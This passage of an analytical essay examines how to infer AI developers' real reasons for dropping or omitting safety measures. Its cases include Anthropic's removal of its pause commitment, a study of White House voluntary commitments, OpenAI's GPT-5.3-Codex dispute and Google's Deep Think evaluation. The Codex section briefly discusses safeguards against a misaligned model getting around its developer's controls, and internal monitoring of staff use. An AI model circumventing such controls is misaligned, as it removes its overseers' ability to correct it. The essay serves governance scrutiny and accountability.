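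The explanations on the list must also exclude one another. A company can be both short of staff and unwilling, so the list needs a separate entry for cases where either reason alone would have been enough. "Unwillingness" covers fear of competitors, direct cost, doubts about the report's value and objections in principle, and the three findings do little to distinguish these.

### The objection that the numbers are invented

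Nobody measured the percentages in this case, and nobody measures them in real cases either. Fairfield and Charman concede that putting numbers on documents and interviews is partly arbitrary and can make vague judgments look precise. Using a range instead of a single figure doesn't solve this, because the ends of the range are arbitrary too. The problem is worst when the evidence conflicts, because a small change in one number can then reverse the conclusion. The work is also slow. Their numerical analysis of the Chilean reform was longer than the original article, which also covered three other cases.

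The main defence of the numbers is that they show where two people disagree. Suppose a critic of the developer starts from even odds and accepts all three ratios, which brings him to 96%. A defender of the developer starts from odds of 1 to 4. She accepts the first two ratios but thinks the refused offer is worthless as evidence, because companies often turn outsiders away to protect trade secrets. The two ratios she accepts multiply to 6, which brings her to 1.5 to 1, or 60%.

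The two can use the numbers to see that they agree about the commercial report and the hiring requests, and that much of their disagreement is over the laboratory's offer. Otherwise they might argue about whether the company can be trusted. They can investigate the disagreement by checking whether the company lets outside contractors work with its unreleased models for other purposes. The arithmetic cannot settle who is right about the offer. Because the two will also still have different priors, it can be better to publish the likelihood ratios and let readers supply their own priors. There is little need for numbers if every finding clearly favours the same explanation.

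### How US employment law tests a stated reason

American courts have tested employers' stated reasons for half a century without numbers. An employer who dismisses someone because of her race seldom admits it, so the Supreme Court set out a procedure for such cases in *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* in 1973. LexBlog's *McDonnell Douglas and the Convincing Mosaic* (2025) describes its three steps:

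1. The employee presents enough evidence to raise a suspicion of discrimination, for instance that she was qualified for the job and lost it.
2. The employer gives a legitimate, non-discriminatory reason for the decision.
3. The employee shows that this reason is a pretext for discrimination.

Someone investigating an AI developer can follow the same order, first showing that a safety measure was available and that comparable developers used it, then getting the company's reason for leaving it out, and finally testing that reason.

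The most useful part of the doctrine for this purpose is its list of warning signs. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces these laws, collected them in its guidance on retaliation (punishing an employee for complaining about discrimination). Each sign has a counterpart among AI developers.

- **Shifting explanations.** An employer gives one reason in the dismissal meeting and another to the agency. A developer might blame a busy team in May and the risk of helping attackers in July. The change counts for less if the company learned something new in between.
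- **Better treatment of comparable cases.** An employer punishes one worker for something it overlooks in others. A developer might say that it had no time for a safety report, yet have produced one for a similar model with the same team.
- **Suspicious timing.** The punishment follows soon after the complaint. A developer might drop a test days after a rival announces a release.
- **Departure from procedure.** In one of the agency's examples, a shop dismisses a saleswoman of more than ten years' standing for swapping a shift without 48 hours' notice, although staff there commonly swapped on the same day. A developer might skip an approval meeting that it had held before every earlier launch.

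None of these signs is conclusive, and each has its own likelihood ratio. The guidance also describes what amounts to a hoop test: the employer cannot have retaliated for the employee's complaint if nobody involved in the decision knew of it.

Even proof of a bad motive does not always show that the motive caused the decision. To win a retaliation case against a private employer, the employee must show that the employer would not have acted as it did without the retaliatory motive. In another of the EEOC's examples, managers admit to being "mad" at an employee for filing a complaint. The employee still loses, because the employee was fired for repeated safety violations and insubordination, and the managers had warned of dismissal before the complaint. Similarly, an email showing that a developer's executives resented a safety rule would not prove that resentment led them to ignore it.

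Some judges think the pretext step asks too much of employees. Justices Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch argued in June 2025 that it goes beyond the text of the law (Bloomberg Government, *Two Justices Back Critics of Pretext in Job Discrimination Test*), but the Supreme Court declined in January 2026 to reconsider the framework (Sheridan and Myers, 2026, *The U.S. Supreme Court Rejects the Opportunity to Overturn McDonnell Douglas*). An investigator of AI companies should not require proof that the stated reason is false either, because it may be true but incomplete.

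The method is also harder to apply to AI developers. Courts can compel an employer to hand over documents and answer questions under oath, which most outsiders cannot do. Courts can also compare many workers at a large employer, but there are only a handful of frontier developers, and no two are in quite the same position. Finally, a court only has to decide whether one forbidden motive influenced the employer's decision, while an AI company may have left out a measure for any of seven reasons, most of them legal.

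A further limit is that disproving a stated reason does not establish which other reason was the real one. *St. Mary's Honor Center v. Hicks*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1993, concerned Melvin Hicks, a Black shift commander at a Missouri halfway house who was demoted and then fired. The trial court found that the employer's stated reasons were not the real ones. Hicks was the only supervisor punished for his subordinates' violations, colleagues who did worse were treated more leniently, and his boss had provoked the quarrel that led to his dismissal. But Hicks lost because the court also found that he had proved a crusade against him without proving that it was racial rather than personal.

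The Supreme Court held that a court need not find discrimination just because it disbelieves the employer. Showing that the employer's reason is obviously contrived often helps the employee, but it does not necessarily prove the employee's theory. The majority added that disbelieving a company is different from finding that it lied, because a company has to rely on what its employees say about their own state of mind. Four justices dissented, objecting that an employee would now have to rule out every innocent explanation a judge might find in the record, including ones the employer had never offered.

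Critics of AI companies also need evidence for their own explanations, because disproving a company's explanation does not establish theirs. Suppose a company blames a lack of staff, and an investigator starts by giving that explanation, direct cost, fear of competitors and disorganisation a 25% probability each. If the investigator then proves that the company had plenty of staff, and that finding is equally probable under the other three explanations, each rises to only 33%. The company's false claim may itself be a clue, but companies have many things to hide. The EEOC notes that an employer may give a false reason to cover up embarrassing facts. Similarly, an AI developer might blame a stretched team because it would rather not admit that everyone forgot about a report.

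## Reading the reasons companies give in public

A company's public explanation is usually the first evidence outsiders get about a decision, and sometimes the only evidence for months. Its value depends on what the company would have said if its real reason had been different.

### When a statement carries information

Cheap talk is a statement that carries no penalty for the speaker if it is false. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows how much a listener can learn from cheap talk when the speaker and listener want different things.

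Suppose a company knows how dangerous its new model is, on a scale from 0 to 100. A regulator, who thinks every number is equally likely, must decide how strict the precautions should be. She wants the strictness to match the danger, and the company wants it 10 points lower. If she believed the company's report, a company with a model at 50 would report 40. Knowing that, she would add 10, and the company would then report 30, so she can't take any exact figure at face value.

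A vaguer message works better. Suppose the company says only "low" or "high", and both sides take "low" to mean anything below 70. The regulator sets the strictness at the middle of the range, which is 35 for "low" and 85 for "high". A company with a model at 70 would like a strictness of 60, which is 25 points from either, so it does not care which word it uses. With a safer model it prefers 35 and says "low", and with a more dangerous one it prefers 85 and says "high", because it does not want precautions that are far too weak either. It therefore tells the truth, although nobody can punish it for lying.

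The reassuring word, "low", covers 70 points of the scale and the alarming word only 30, so the regulator learns much more from an alarm. If the company wanted strictness 20 points lower, "low" would cover everything up to 90. If it wanted strictness 25 or more points lower, she would learn nothing from what it said. This assumes the company knows the danger. If its staff have a motivated belief that the model is safe, they will say "low" sincerely and still mislead her.

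A speaker's aims also depend on the audience. When Anthropic filed to sell shares in October 2026, it told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026). This would be a striking admission in an interview, but leaving it out of a share prospectus could cost the company more than including it, because American securities law lets investors sue over undisclosed material risks.

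American courts normally exclude second-hand testimony, but they can accept an absent witness's statement if it was so damaging to the speaker that a reasonable person would have made it only if it were true. It is hard to tell how much an admission really damages a company, because that depends on the other explanations available. Fear of competitors is an unflattering reason for skipping a precaution, but it sounds better than greed or carelessness, so a company hiding either of those might readily say it feared its competitors.

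### Whether to take a stated reason at face value

People who would take a company at its word usually assume, first, that executives know why they made a decision. That is plausible when the decision took months of drafts and meetings, although people can misjudge their own motives even then. The second premise is that lying is risky when many employees watched the decision and any of them could contradict the official story. This is a good reason to expect few outright lies, but it does little to rule out selective truths, since employees can't expose a true statement as false. The third premise is that a company inventing a reason would invent a more attractive one, which is more persuasive the more embarrassing the stated reason is. If all three premises hold, the stated reason probably played some part in the decision, but it may not have been decisive.

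A cynic argues that a company would have given the same explanation whatever its reason, because it gains from being believed and outsiders cannot check what it says. The first premise is nearly always true. The second is often true at first, but less so once staff leave or a court obtains documents.

This conclusion doesn't follow from the premises. A company that wants to look good still has to say something consistent with what its staff, customers and rivals already know, so its true reason affects which explanations it can give. Even if the cynic is right, the company is equally likely to give the explanation whether or not it is true (a likelihood ratio of 1), and an observer should keep the opinion she had before the company spoke. To treat the explanation as evidence of its opposite, she would need grounds for thinking that companies with something to hide give it more often than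 companies without.

Neither argument settles much in general. Both depend on how likely someone with a given motive was to use particular words, so they are best tried out on a decision that several people at one company explained in detail.

### Three accounts of why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. If a model had certain dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to have the matching safeguards in place. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reproduces the central passage of the first version, in which Anthropic committed to pause training or delay releases whenever its models advanced faster than its ability to comply. Anthropic activated the third level, ASL-3, in May 2025. It left the higher levels largely undefined,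 but staff generally understood them to require protecting a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, from state-backed thieves.

On 24 February 2026, version 3.0 removed the promise to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now begins with recommendations for the whole industry and leaves the company's own plans to a separate Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that Anthropic expressly does not call hard commitments. The company also publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. It has amended the policy several times since, and Anthropic (2026) lists version 3.4, in force from 8 July, as current.

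The official explanation came with the new policy. Anthropic (2026) blamed a combination of three problems:

- **Ambiguous thresholds.** Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial also gave unclear results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.
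- **An anti-regulatory climate.** Governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and discussion of safety had made little headway at the federal level in the United States.
- **Safeguards that one firm cannot achieve alone.** Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged that security against the most capable attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community.

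Anthropic added that it could have defined the higher levels to make compliance easy, but had rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME magazine that it wouldn't help anyone if the company stopped training models, and that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". He argued that if Anthropic stopped while others continued, it would probably lose its relevance as an innovator that understands the frontier. He denied that the company was giving in to market incentives or making a U-turn.

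Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, published a much longer account on the same day and said the views were his own. He said the change was mainly about learning from design flaws. He denied that any recent discovery about the prospects for regulation had prompted it, since he had given up hope of sufficient regulation well before. He had been pressing for the new approach since February 2025. He also described an "enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities, or that safeguards were on track, so that the old policy would not force a pause, but he did not think Anthropic had actually made any unreasonable calls.

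The table sets the three accounts against the seven explanations for leaving a safety measure unused.

| Explanation | Anthropic's post | Kaplan | Karnofsky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of losing ground to competitors | Implied: the hardest safeguards need collective action | Main reason, but not for the sake of the market | Yes: a pause would encourage rivals |
| Direct cost | Implied at the higher levels | Not given | Yes: large costs for modest gains in safety |
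| Doubt that the measure works | Yes: the thresholds were ambiguous | Yes: stopping would help nobody | Main reason: the policy was badly designed |
| Belief that the risk is low | No: the company cannot show that it is low | Only that Anthropic adds no risk if others go ahead | Thinks current risk is not high, but does not give this as the reason |
| Lack of staff or skill | Yes: testing is immature and the best security is out of reach | Not given | Yes: no way to reach the security standard in time |
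| Objection in principle | No | No | No: his objection to rigid promises is practical |
| Oversight or disorganisation | No | No | No: the change took a year of work |

### Agreements and conflicts between the accounts

All three accounts rest on the idea that Anthropic would not make the world much safer by stopping alone. This idea combines two reasons not to pause. If Anthropic paused while others went on, it would lose customers, staff and investors, which is the competitive loss L in the earlier model of a firm's decision. The pause would also do less good because others would build dangerous models anyway, which reduces the benefit B. An executive who cares only about money and one who cares only about preventing a catastrophe could therefore both say that it makes no sense to stop while competitors are moving ahead quickly.

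If a law made every rival stop too, both obstacles would shrink or disappear, so competition can be the decisive cause even if Kaplan is sincere in denying that market incentives were behind the change. His denial is weak evidence of which of the two considerations motivated the company, because most executives who cared only about money would also deny it to a journalist. The fear of losing relevance fits both motives, since a company at the frontier has more revenue and more influence over how the industry behaves.

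The two accounts of what Anthropic was able to do differ mainly in emphasis. "Safeguards that one firm cannot achieve alone" could mean that no company knows how to build them, or that a company could build them if it paused model development for long enough, which it will not do while rivals continue. Karnofsky's account includes the second meaning. He saw no plausible way to reach the required security in time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or putting security so far ahead of everything else that the effect would be similar. The obstacle looks more technical in the official post.

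The accounts seem to conflict on the role of politics. Anthropic's post lists the anti-regulatory climate among the causes of the change, whereas Karnofsky denies that news about regulation prompted it. Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, was closer to the post when he said the company had misjudged what the environment for policy and coordination would look like by 2026. These statements are compatible if something else prompted the change but it would not have happened without the political climate. Karnofsky wrote that the situation might be different if there were broad political will to slow AI down as far as safety required.

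The official post and Karnofsky give different impressions of what Anthropic would have done if its rivals had faced the same rules. The post suggests that Anthropic would have accepted the demanding safeguards, since it recommends them for the whole industry. But several of Karnofsky's complaints would have applied even under a law that bound every company. He thought that the old policy had led Anthropic to concentrate on protecting model weights, perhaps at the expense of more ordinary security work, and that the policy's goals came from abstract ideas of what would make risk low, without regard to whether anyone could achieve them.

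The conflict becomes smaller once we separate the two things that version 3.0 removed: a set of fixed thresholds, each with its own required safeguards, and the promise to stop if those safeguards were not ready. Ambiguous thresholds are a good reason to rewrite the thresholds, but they don't explain why Anthropic removed the promise instead of attaching it to better ones. Karnofsky's explanation for that is mainly about competitors. He thought a slowdown might be right if the rest of the industry could be relied on to do the same, but he expected a lone pause to make Anthropic look alarmist and help its competitors raise money and recruit. He also argued that nobody can specify in advance when a lone pause would be wise, but that too depends largely on how other developers and governments would respond. On his own account, design flaws explain the end of the fixed thresholds much better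 than the end of the promise to stop.

His remark about pressure deserves more weight than Kaplan's denial, because it gives critics a reason to distrust Anthropic's earlier assessments of its models. But it was not entirely against his interest, since he was arguing for removing the commitment and the pressure was one of his arguments. He is also married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, so his household gains if the company does well. He also conceded that Anthropic was responsible for the widespread impression that it had bound itself. That went further against his interest, because it gave the critics their main charge and the case for the new policy did not need it.

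Anthropic's staff had clearly discussed the matter for months, so the agreement between the three accounts about pausing alone is little more evidence than one account would be. The points on which Karnofsky differs from the official post are better evidence that he was describing his own reasons.

### The dispute over broken promises

Many of the critics did not want Anthropic to keep its promise. Oliver Habryka, who heads the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure, called the old policy unworkable and thought the company was right to abandon it. He would like Anthropic to stop scaling and campaign for a general pause, but not because of a promise it had made by mistake. He complained that Anthropic's staff had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, and that some had said they were ready to pause if they couldn't protect their models from state-backed hackers. He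 argued that the company and its staff had benefited greatly from that impression, since it made their work at the frontier socially acceptable.

Habryka's main example was an exchange with Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher. Someone had complained that the policy did not make clear when the company would pause. Hubinger replied that the conditions were very clear, pointed to the passage in bold on the second page, and called such criticism lazy. After the policy changed, Hubinger answered that he had been describing the thresholds it set and had never claimed that Anthropic could not change them. His colleague Drake Thomas also thought the quotation was a poor example, but expected that exchanges like those Habryka described had happened.

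Thomas admitted more fault than the official post did. He wrote that no version of the policy had defined "commitment", and that much of what Anthropic and its employees said in 2023 and 2024 had sounded far more ironclad than the new policy. He called this poor judgement and included his own statements in the criticism. When Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher, asked whether the company had used the commitments to recruit people worried about safety, Thomas answered that they had played some role, though a smaller one than earlier talk of Anthropic not pushing the frontier of AI capabilities.

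Mowshowitz agreed with Habryka that Anthropic had broken promises that people relied on. He credited the company for announcing the change in advance instead of waiting until a model crossed a threshold. He also pointed out that public anger was the only thing that had ever enforced the commitments, so Anthropic could not reasonably treat it as another reason to drop them.

The promise of 2023 was itself close to cheap talk. It demanded little at the time, because the expensive thresholds were years away, and it brought the company recruits and goodwill. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding critic of AI companies, claims that, with one exception he can recall, they have always abandoned an expensive safety promise when the time came to keep it. Anthropic's record under the policy fits part of this pattern. It carried out the ASL-3 safeguards, which it describes as having a reasonable cost, and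 dropped the levels that would have been ruinous. However, a company that dropped only the promises it couldn't achieve would have the same record.

Anthropic's defenders correctly point out that the company had always reserved the right to revise the policy. That is a good answer to the charge that the change violated the policy, but it does not explain why Anthropic revised it when it did. Mowshowitz also noted that the first version implied a stricter standard for changes than the company eventually applied.

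The other reply concerns an escape clause and bears more on motive. Version 2 allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic reasoned that it would then add only a small further risk. To do so, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger from AI, including its own systems, and make a serious case to the US government for regulation. Anthropic wrote this clause before it needed it, which is strong evidence that it did not invent the argument about rivals in 2026 to cover some other motive.

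If rivals were the reason for the change, Anthropic could have waited for one of them to trigger the clause. As Mowshowitz reads version 3.0, the company is now willing to reach the dangerous thresholds first unless others explicitly commit not to. Karnofsky answered that staff could not work from two incompatible plans, and that abandoning a promise at the last moment would teach other companies to drop theirs as soon as they became inconvenient. A more cynical explanation is that using the clause would have meant announcing that Anthropic's own products were dangerous. The new policy does not entirely remove that embarrassment, because according to Karnofsky, if the company goes ahead with a high-risk system, it must still explain in a Risk Report how its precautions compare with its competitors' and what it has done to raise public awareness.

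The dispute returned when Anthropic went public. On 18 November 2026, the day before trading began, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety released *The MisAnthropic Statement*, whose signatories accuse the company of using safety branding to court investors, employees and the public while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges". Constantin reported in *‘Not a safe AI company’* (2026) that the Center's accompanying announcement named the February change as one of its charges. By 24 November the statement had more than 1,000 signatories, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

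"Quietly" is a poor description of what happened in February, when Anthropic published a long explanation and its chief scientist spoke to TIME. The statement is also a public claim, and should face the same tests as the company's. Most signatories had no inside knowledge of the decision, so a thousand signatures are little better than one as evidence of why Anthropic made it. A few work at other AI companies, but most of the rest had little to lose or gain by signing. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, did suggest a motive when he warned of a company that "convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". This is a charge of motivated belief, which could be true even if Kaplan and Karnofsky are sincere.

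In October, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already answered similar criticism from Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises him as defending both the February change and a separate compliance document as necessary for flexibility. This is closer to Karnofsky's account than to Kaplan's, but it is weak evidence because any company that drops a promise becomes more flexible, whatever its reason. Most of Amodei's reply offered evidence from the company's actions instead of its explanations. It listed decisions that he said had made AI safer at a cost to the company, including a delay of about four months in the general release of its most capable models, as *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reported.

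### What the statements can establish

The public statements alone make some of the seven explanations less likely. Nobody at Anthropic attributed the change to an oversight, and a year of drafts makes one very unlikely. Belief that the risk is low is also a weak candidate for the main cause, since the company publicly conceded that it could not show that the risk was low for biology. Claiming that it could would have been more convenient for a company that wanted to excuse itself.

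Later in the year, it became less likely that Anthropic objected in principle to binding itself. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amodei called for a slower race in September. In November, his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) promised that for 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic would not use it for research aimed at making future AI more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the offer so inadequate that he could hardly comment on it. But a company that objected to all unilateral promises would not have made even this one. The short period suggests that Anthropic is deterred by what it would lose by waiting longer, or doubts that a longer wait would help.

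Of the remaining candidates, which are competition, direct cost and doubt about the measure, the statements best support competition as a decisive cause of the decision to drop the pause. Kaplan names it, the official post's call for collective action depends on it, and Karnofsky returns to it whenever he discusses stopping alone. The escape clause shows that Anthropic was considering competition long before 2026. This is a judgement about probabilities, and Karnofsky answered only "perhaps" to the crucial question of whether a slowdown would be right if everyone else slowed down too.

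The statements can't establish whether Anthropic feared the commercial loss or thought that a lone pause would be useless. Its statements to investors show only that the loss would have been large. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the October filing as a warning that the company will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI systems to do the work of improving AI, and as a refusal to slow down on its own. In February, Kaplan had played down the market when speaking to a public that worries about profit overriding safety. Investors, by contrast, want to hear that a company takes its competitors seriously. Both descriptions can be true, though each audience heard the one it would have preferred.

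Karnofsky wrote in February that he had private notes on when Anthropic should pause alone, and that he might turn them into something public. These could help to tell the two motives apart. Fear of commercial loss would become a less likely explanation if the notes included a case where a pause would persuade governments to act but Anthropic would lose its place at the frontier, and if the company endorsed them before that case arose. The notes would not help if Anthropic were already so far ahead in every case that it would lose nothing by pausing.

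## What companies' conduct shows and what it cannot show

A company can say whatever suits its audience, but it gives something up when it delays a release or pays testers. Economists who distrust statements therefore often look at choices. Revealed preference is what those choices imply about someone's values, given their beliefs and options.

### Inferring values from choices

Paul Samuelson introduced the idea of revealed preference in 1938 so that economists could study consumers without guessing how satisfied they felt. If a shopper buys tea when she could have bought coffee for the same money, her choice reveals that she prefers tea. Samuelson's main condition was that her choices be consistent, so she must not buy coffee on another day when she could again have bought the tea. By the same logic, a developer that released a model when it could have tested it for another month valued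 the earlier release more than the extra testing.

Amartya Sen objected, in work from the 1970s onwards, that choices also reflect beliefs and constraints. In one of his examples, someone would rather have tea at an acquaintance's house than go home, but goes home when the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine. This breaks Samuelson's condition, but the offer of cocaine changed the guest's beliefs about the host, not the guest's tastes. In another of Sen's examples, a guest wants the last apple in the bowl but leaves it there to be polite.

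The same problem affects B, the benefit in the earlier model of a firm's decision, because B combines the firm's estimate of the harm with how much the firm cares about it. Suppose a measure would fully prevent a harm of 400. A firm that cares fully about the harm but thinks it has a 1% chance of happening has a B of 4. So does a firm that thinks the chance is 10% but gives the harm only a tenth of its proper weight. If the measure costs 8, both firms decline it, and an observer can't tell from their conduct which firm is optimistic and which is callous.

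Anthropic's omission of human uplift trials for Claude Opus 4.7 is a real example, and at least three explanations fit.

| Explanation | What the company thought or lacked | What should bring the trials back |
|---|---|---|
| Unwillingness | The trial would be informative, but not worth the delay or expense | Rivals accept the same delay, or someone else pays |
| Doubt | The trial would finish too late and settle too little | A faster or more reliable design |
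| Incapacity | No laboratory or suitable participants were available in time | An outside laboratory offers both |

In February 2026, Anthropic complained that a long laboratory trial had given unclear results, which supports doubt as the explanation for not adopting a safety measure. But a company that just wanted to save time could have made the same complaint.

### Comparisons that narrow the explanations

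An investigator can learn more by comparing several choices, such as one developer's decisions about measures with different costs. If a firm adopts cheap measures but leaves out an equally useful expensive one, cost is a good explanation. If it pays for the expensive measure and leaves out a cheap one, something else is probably stopping it. OpenAI and Anthropic both arrange outside testing and pay bounties for flaws in their models, yet neither watermarks text, so the direct cost of a watermark is unlikely to be the main obstacle. They may doubt that watermarks work, a reason OpenAI cites, or fear that customers would move to a rival whose text isn't marked. This comparison is limited because two measures are seldom equally useful.

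Comparing developers on a single safety measure is a better way to test whether a company is unable to adopt it. DeepSeek and Z.ai label AI-written text, so OpenAI, with its resources, could too. But the two Chinese companies are subject to a national standard, so we can infer little from their labels about how much they value labelling. Lack of staff also poorly explains why Google DeepMind and Meta have no published whistleblower policy, since smaller companies have one.

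Comparing a developer's promises with its later conduct also helps. A company that promised a measure accepted it in principle and implied that it was feasible. If the company then leaves the measure out, the more likely explanations are that the measure's burden or the company's beliefs changed, that the company misjudged the difficulty, or that it never expected to carry the measure out. For example, xAI exempted a coding model from a safety threshold it had published only a week earlier, which left little time for much to have changed.

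### Promises to the White House

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of AI companies' promises with their performance. It scored all 16 companies that signed the eight voluntary commitments the White House obtained in 2023 and 2024. The researchers split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no items, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. A company earned a point for each item that its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it had met. Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 company-item pairs. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

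The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), while Apple came last with 13%. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights from theft, averaging 17% in the study's abstract and 23% in its results table. The averages differ because Palantir gets no points in the abstract's figure and full marks in the table. By the abstract's count, eleven companies scored zero on this commitment. Companies averaged 34% on outside reporting of flaws, which covers bounties and similar schemes.

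By contrast, all 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps to advertise them. The average score for marking AI-made sound and images was 92%, but half the companies received full credit automatically because they make no models that produce sound or images. The other eight still averaged 84%.

Suppose companies had kept the promises that were cheap to keep and missed the expensive ones. Disorganisation would then be a less likely explanation, since a disorganised company should miss both kinds. Direct cost and fear of competitors would explain the pattern about equally well, because a measure such as strong protection for model weights is expensive and also slows a company's researchers down. The pattern would not prove that the companies were insincere, because a company that cares about safety but has a limited budget would also start with the cheap measures. To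 show that a company cared little about safety, a critic would need evidence that it declined an expensive measure despite recognising that the benefit would be large.

The actual scores only partly fit the pattern. OpenAI lost points for not reporting its models' limitations or suitable uses, though a few paragraphs might have earned those points. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI, although a public education programme would cost them little. Inadvertent omission or a strict reading of the rubric explains these gaps better than expense does.

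The study also measures what companies disclose rather than what they do, and only one of the eight commitments required public reporting. A conscientious company has more reason to stay silent about security than about its other commitments, since details of its defences could help an attacker. Wang and colleagues answer that at least one company met each security item, so the others could probably disclose more without harm. That is a fair criticism of their secrecy, but it doesn't show how well they protect their models. Some of the companies mostly do not develop models and so have few weights to protect.

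High scores also do not show that signing changed a company's behaviour. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, and the eight that signed two months later averaged 45%, although both groups had more than 15 months before the scoring. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. A company can easily keep a promise to continue what it already does, so keeping that promise is weak evidence of what it would give up for safety.

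### GPT-5.3-Codex and the wording of OpenAI's framework

In February 2026 OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as having High capability in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a group that campaigns for AI companies to keep their safety promises, accused OpenAI of leaving out safeguards that its own framework required. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their frameworks, so the group was also accusing OpenAI of breaking the law. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI was confident it had complied. The California Attorney General's office would not say whether it was investigating.

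The dispute is about a misaligned model, which pursues aims its developer did not intend. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a table listing dangerous capabilities, the risks they create and the safeguards they require. For High cyber capability, the safeguards column requires protection against misalignment before large-scale internal use, with no further condition. The risk column describes a model that gets around OpenAI's controls, but introduces this danger with the words "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction.

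In its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" this wording was ambiguous. OpenAI wrote that it had meant to require the safeguards only when a model had both capabilities, and that it had no evidence of long-range autonomy in this one. Nathan Calvin of Encode replied that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, reached the same conclusion, according to the Midas Project's account (Gallagher, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*).

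The phrase about autonomy dates from April 2025, so OpenAI did not invent the condition in February. But another passage in the framework counts against OpenAI's reading, because it lists a model's lack of autonomous capability as one argument OpenAI could use to show that safeguards against a misaligned model are sufficient. If showing a lack of autonomy is one way to meet the requirement, the requirement must apply before anyone has shown this. OpenAI would then have had to make its case in a formal safeguards report. The critics have the better reading, although the text is less clear than they suggest.

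If they are right, the next question is why OpenAI left the safeguards out. Its own documents show that it applied an uneven standard of proof. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High level in cybersecurity, but treated it as High because it could not rule that out. It could not rule out long-range autonomy with any confidence either, since it admitted that it had no robust test and relied on substitutes such as a coding benchmark. Yet it concluded that the model lacked this capability. Applying the same caution to autonomy would have triggered the missing safeguards.

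Outside tests did not settle how autonomous the model was. The security company Irregular found that the model was weak at planning over long periods and completed none of the scenarios in one benchmark (Irregular's *Model Evaluation*). But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model was still producing new results after tens of hours of work. OpenAI's conclusion was defensible, but not certain enough to explain why OpenAI needed less evidence for this judgement than for the other.

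Inability may have been part of the reason. OpenAI had begun monitoring its staff's use of such models five months earlier, but the system checked their work only afterwards, and the company acknowledged that this was not enough for a safeguards report on internal use. Yet it had time to prepare. Two months before the release, Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that OpenAI was already planning as though each new model could reach the High level, and had noticed that its models could work alone for longer. If OpenAI was short of time in February, that would therefore have been partly due to its earlier priorities.

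A general refusal to put resources into safety does not explain OpenAI's conduct well. Testers spent 3,526 hours attacking the system meant to stop outsiders from misusing the model. OpenAI also accepted many false alarms. On a deliberately hard test set, only 24% of the model answers its monitor flagged were in the restricted categories. The company regarded misuse as the most immediate danger, so its efforts fit well with a belief that the internal risk was low.

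Fear of competitors is also consistent with OpenAI's conduct. Nolan described the release as part of an effort to regain the lead in AI coding, and OpenAI announced the narrower reading together with the product that benefited from it. But the timing would be the same if staff noticed the wording only when a model first reached the threshold. OpenAI also did not rely on the clause that lets it relax its safeguards, if it announces this publicly, when a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without them. The evidence best supports the explanation that OpenAI's safeguards were not ready and that it believed the internal risk was low. It does not show whether competition contributed to that belief.

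### Gemini 3 Deep Think and the missing evaluation

Google's dispute that month was about when an improved model needs a new assessment. On 12 February 2026 Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini models use more computation on hard problems. The updated version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had already evaluated, had scored 31.1%.

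Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) promises a further risk assessment when a later version of a model has "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". It also allows Google to skip steps if an earlier assessment is still appropriate. The Midas Project asked whether Google had published new evaluations. Gallagher reports that a spokesperson first said the existing evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro. After a further question, Google added that it had run additional safety evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch.

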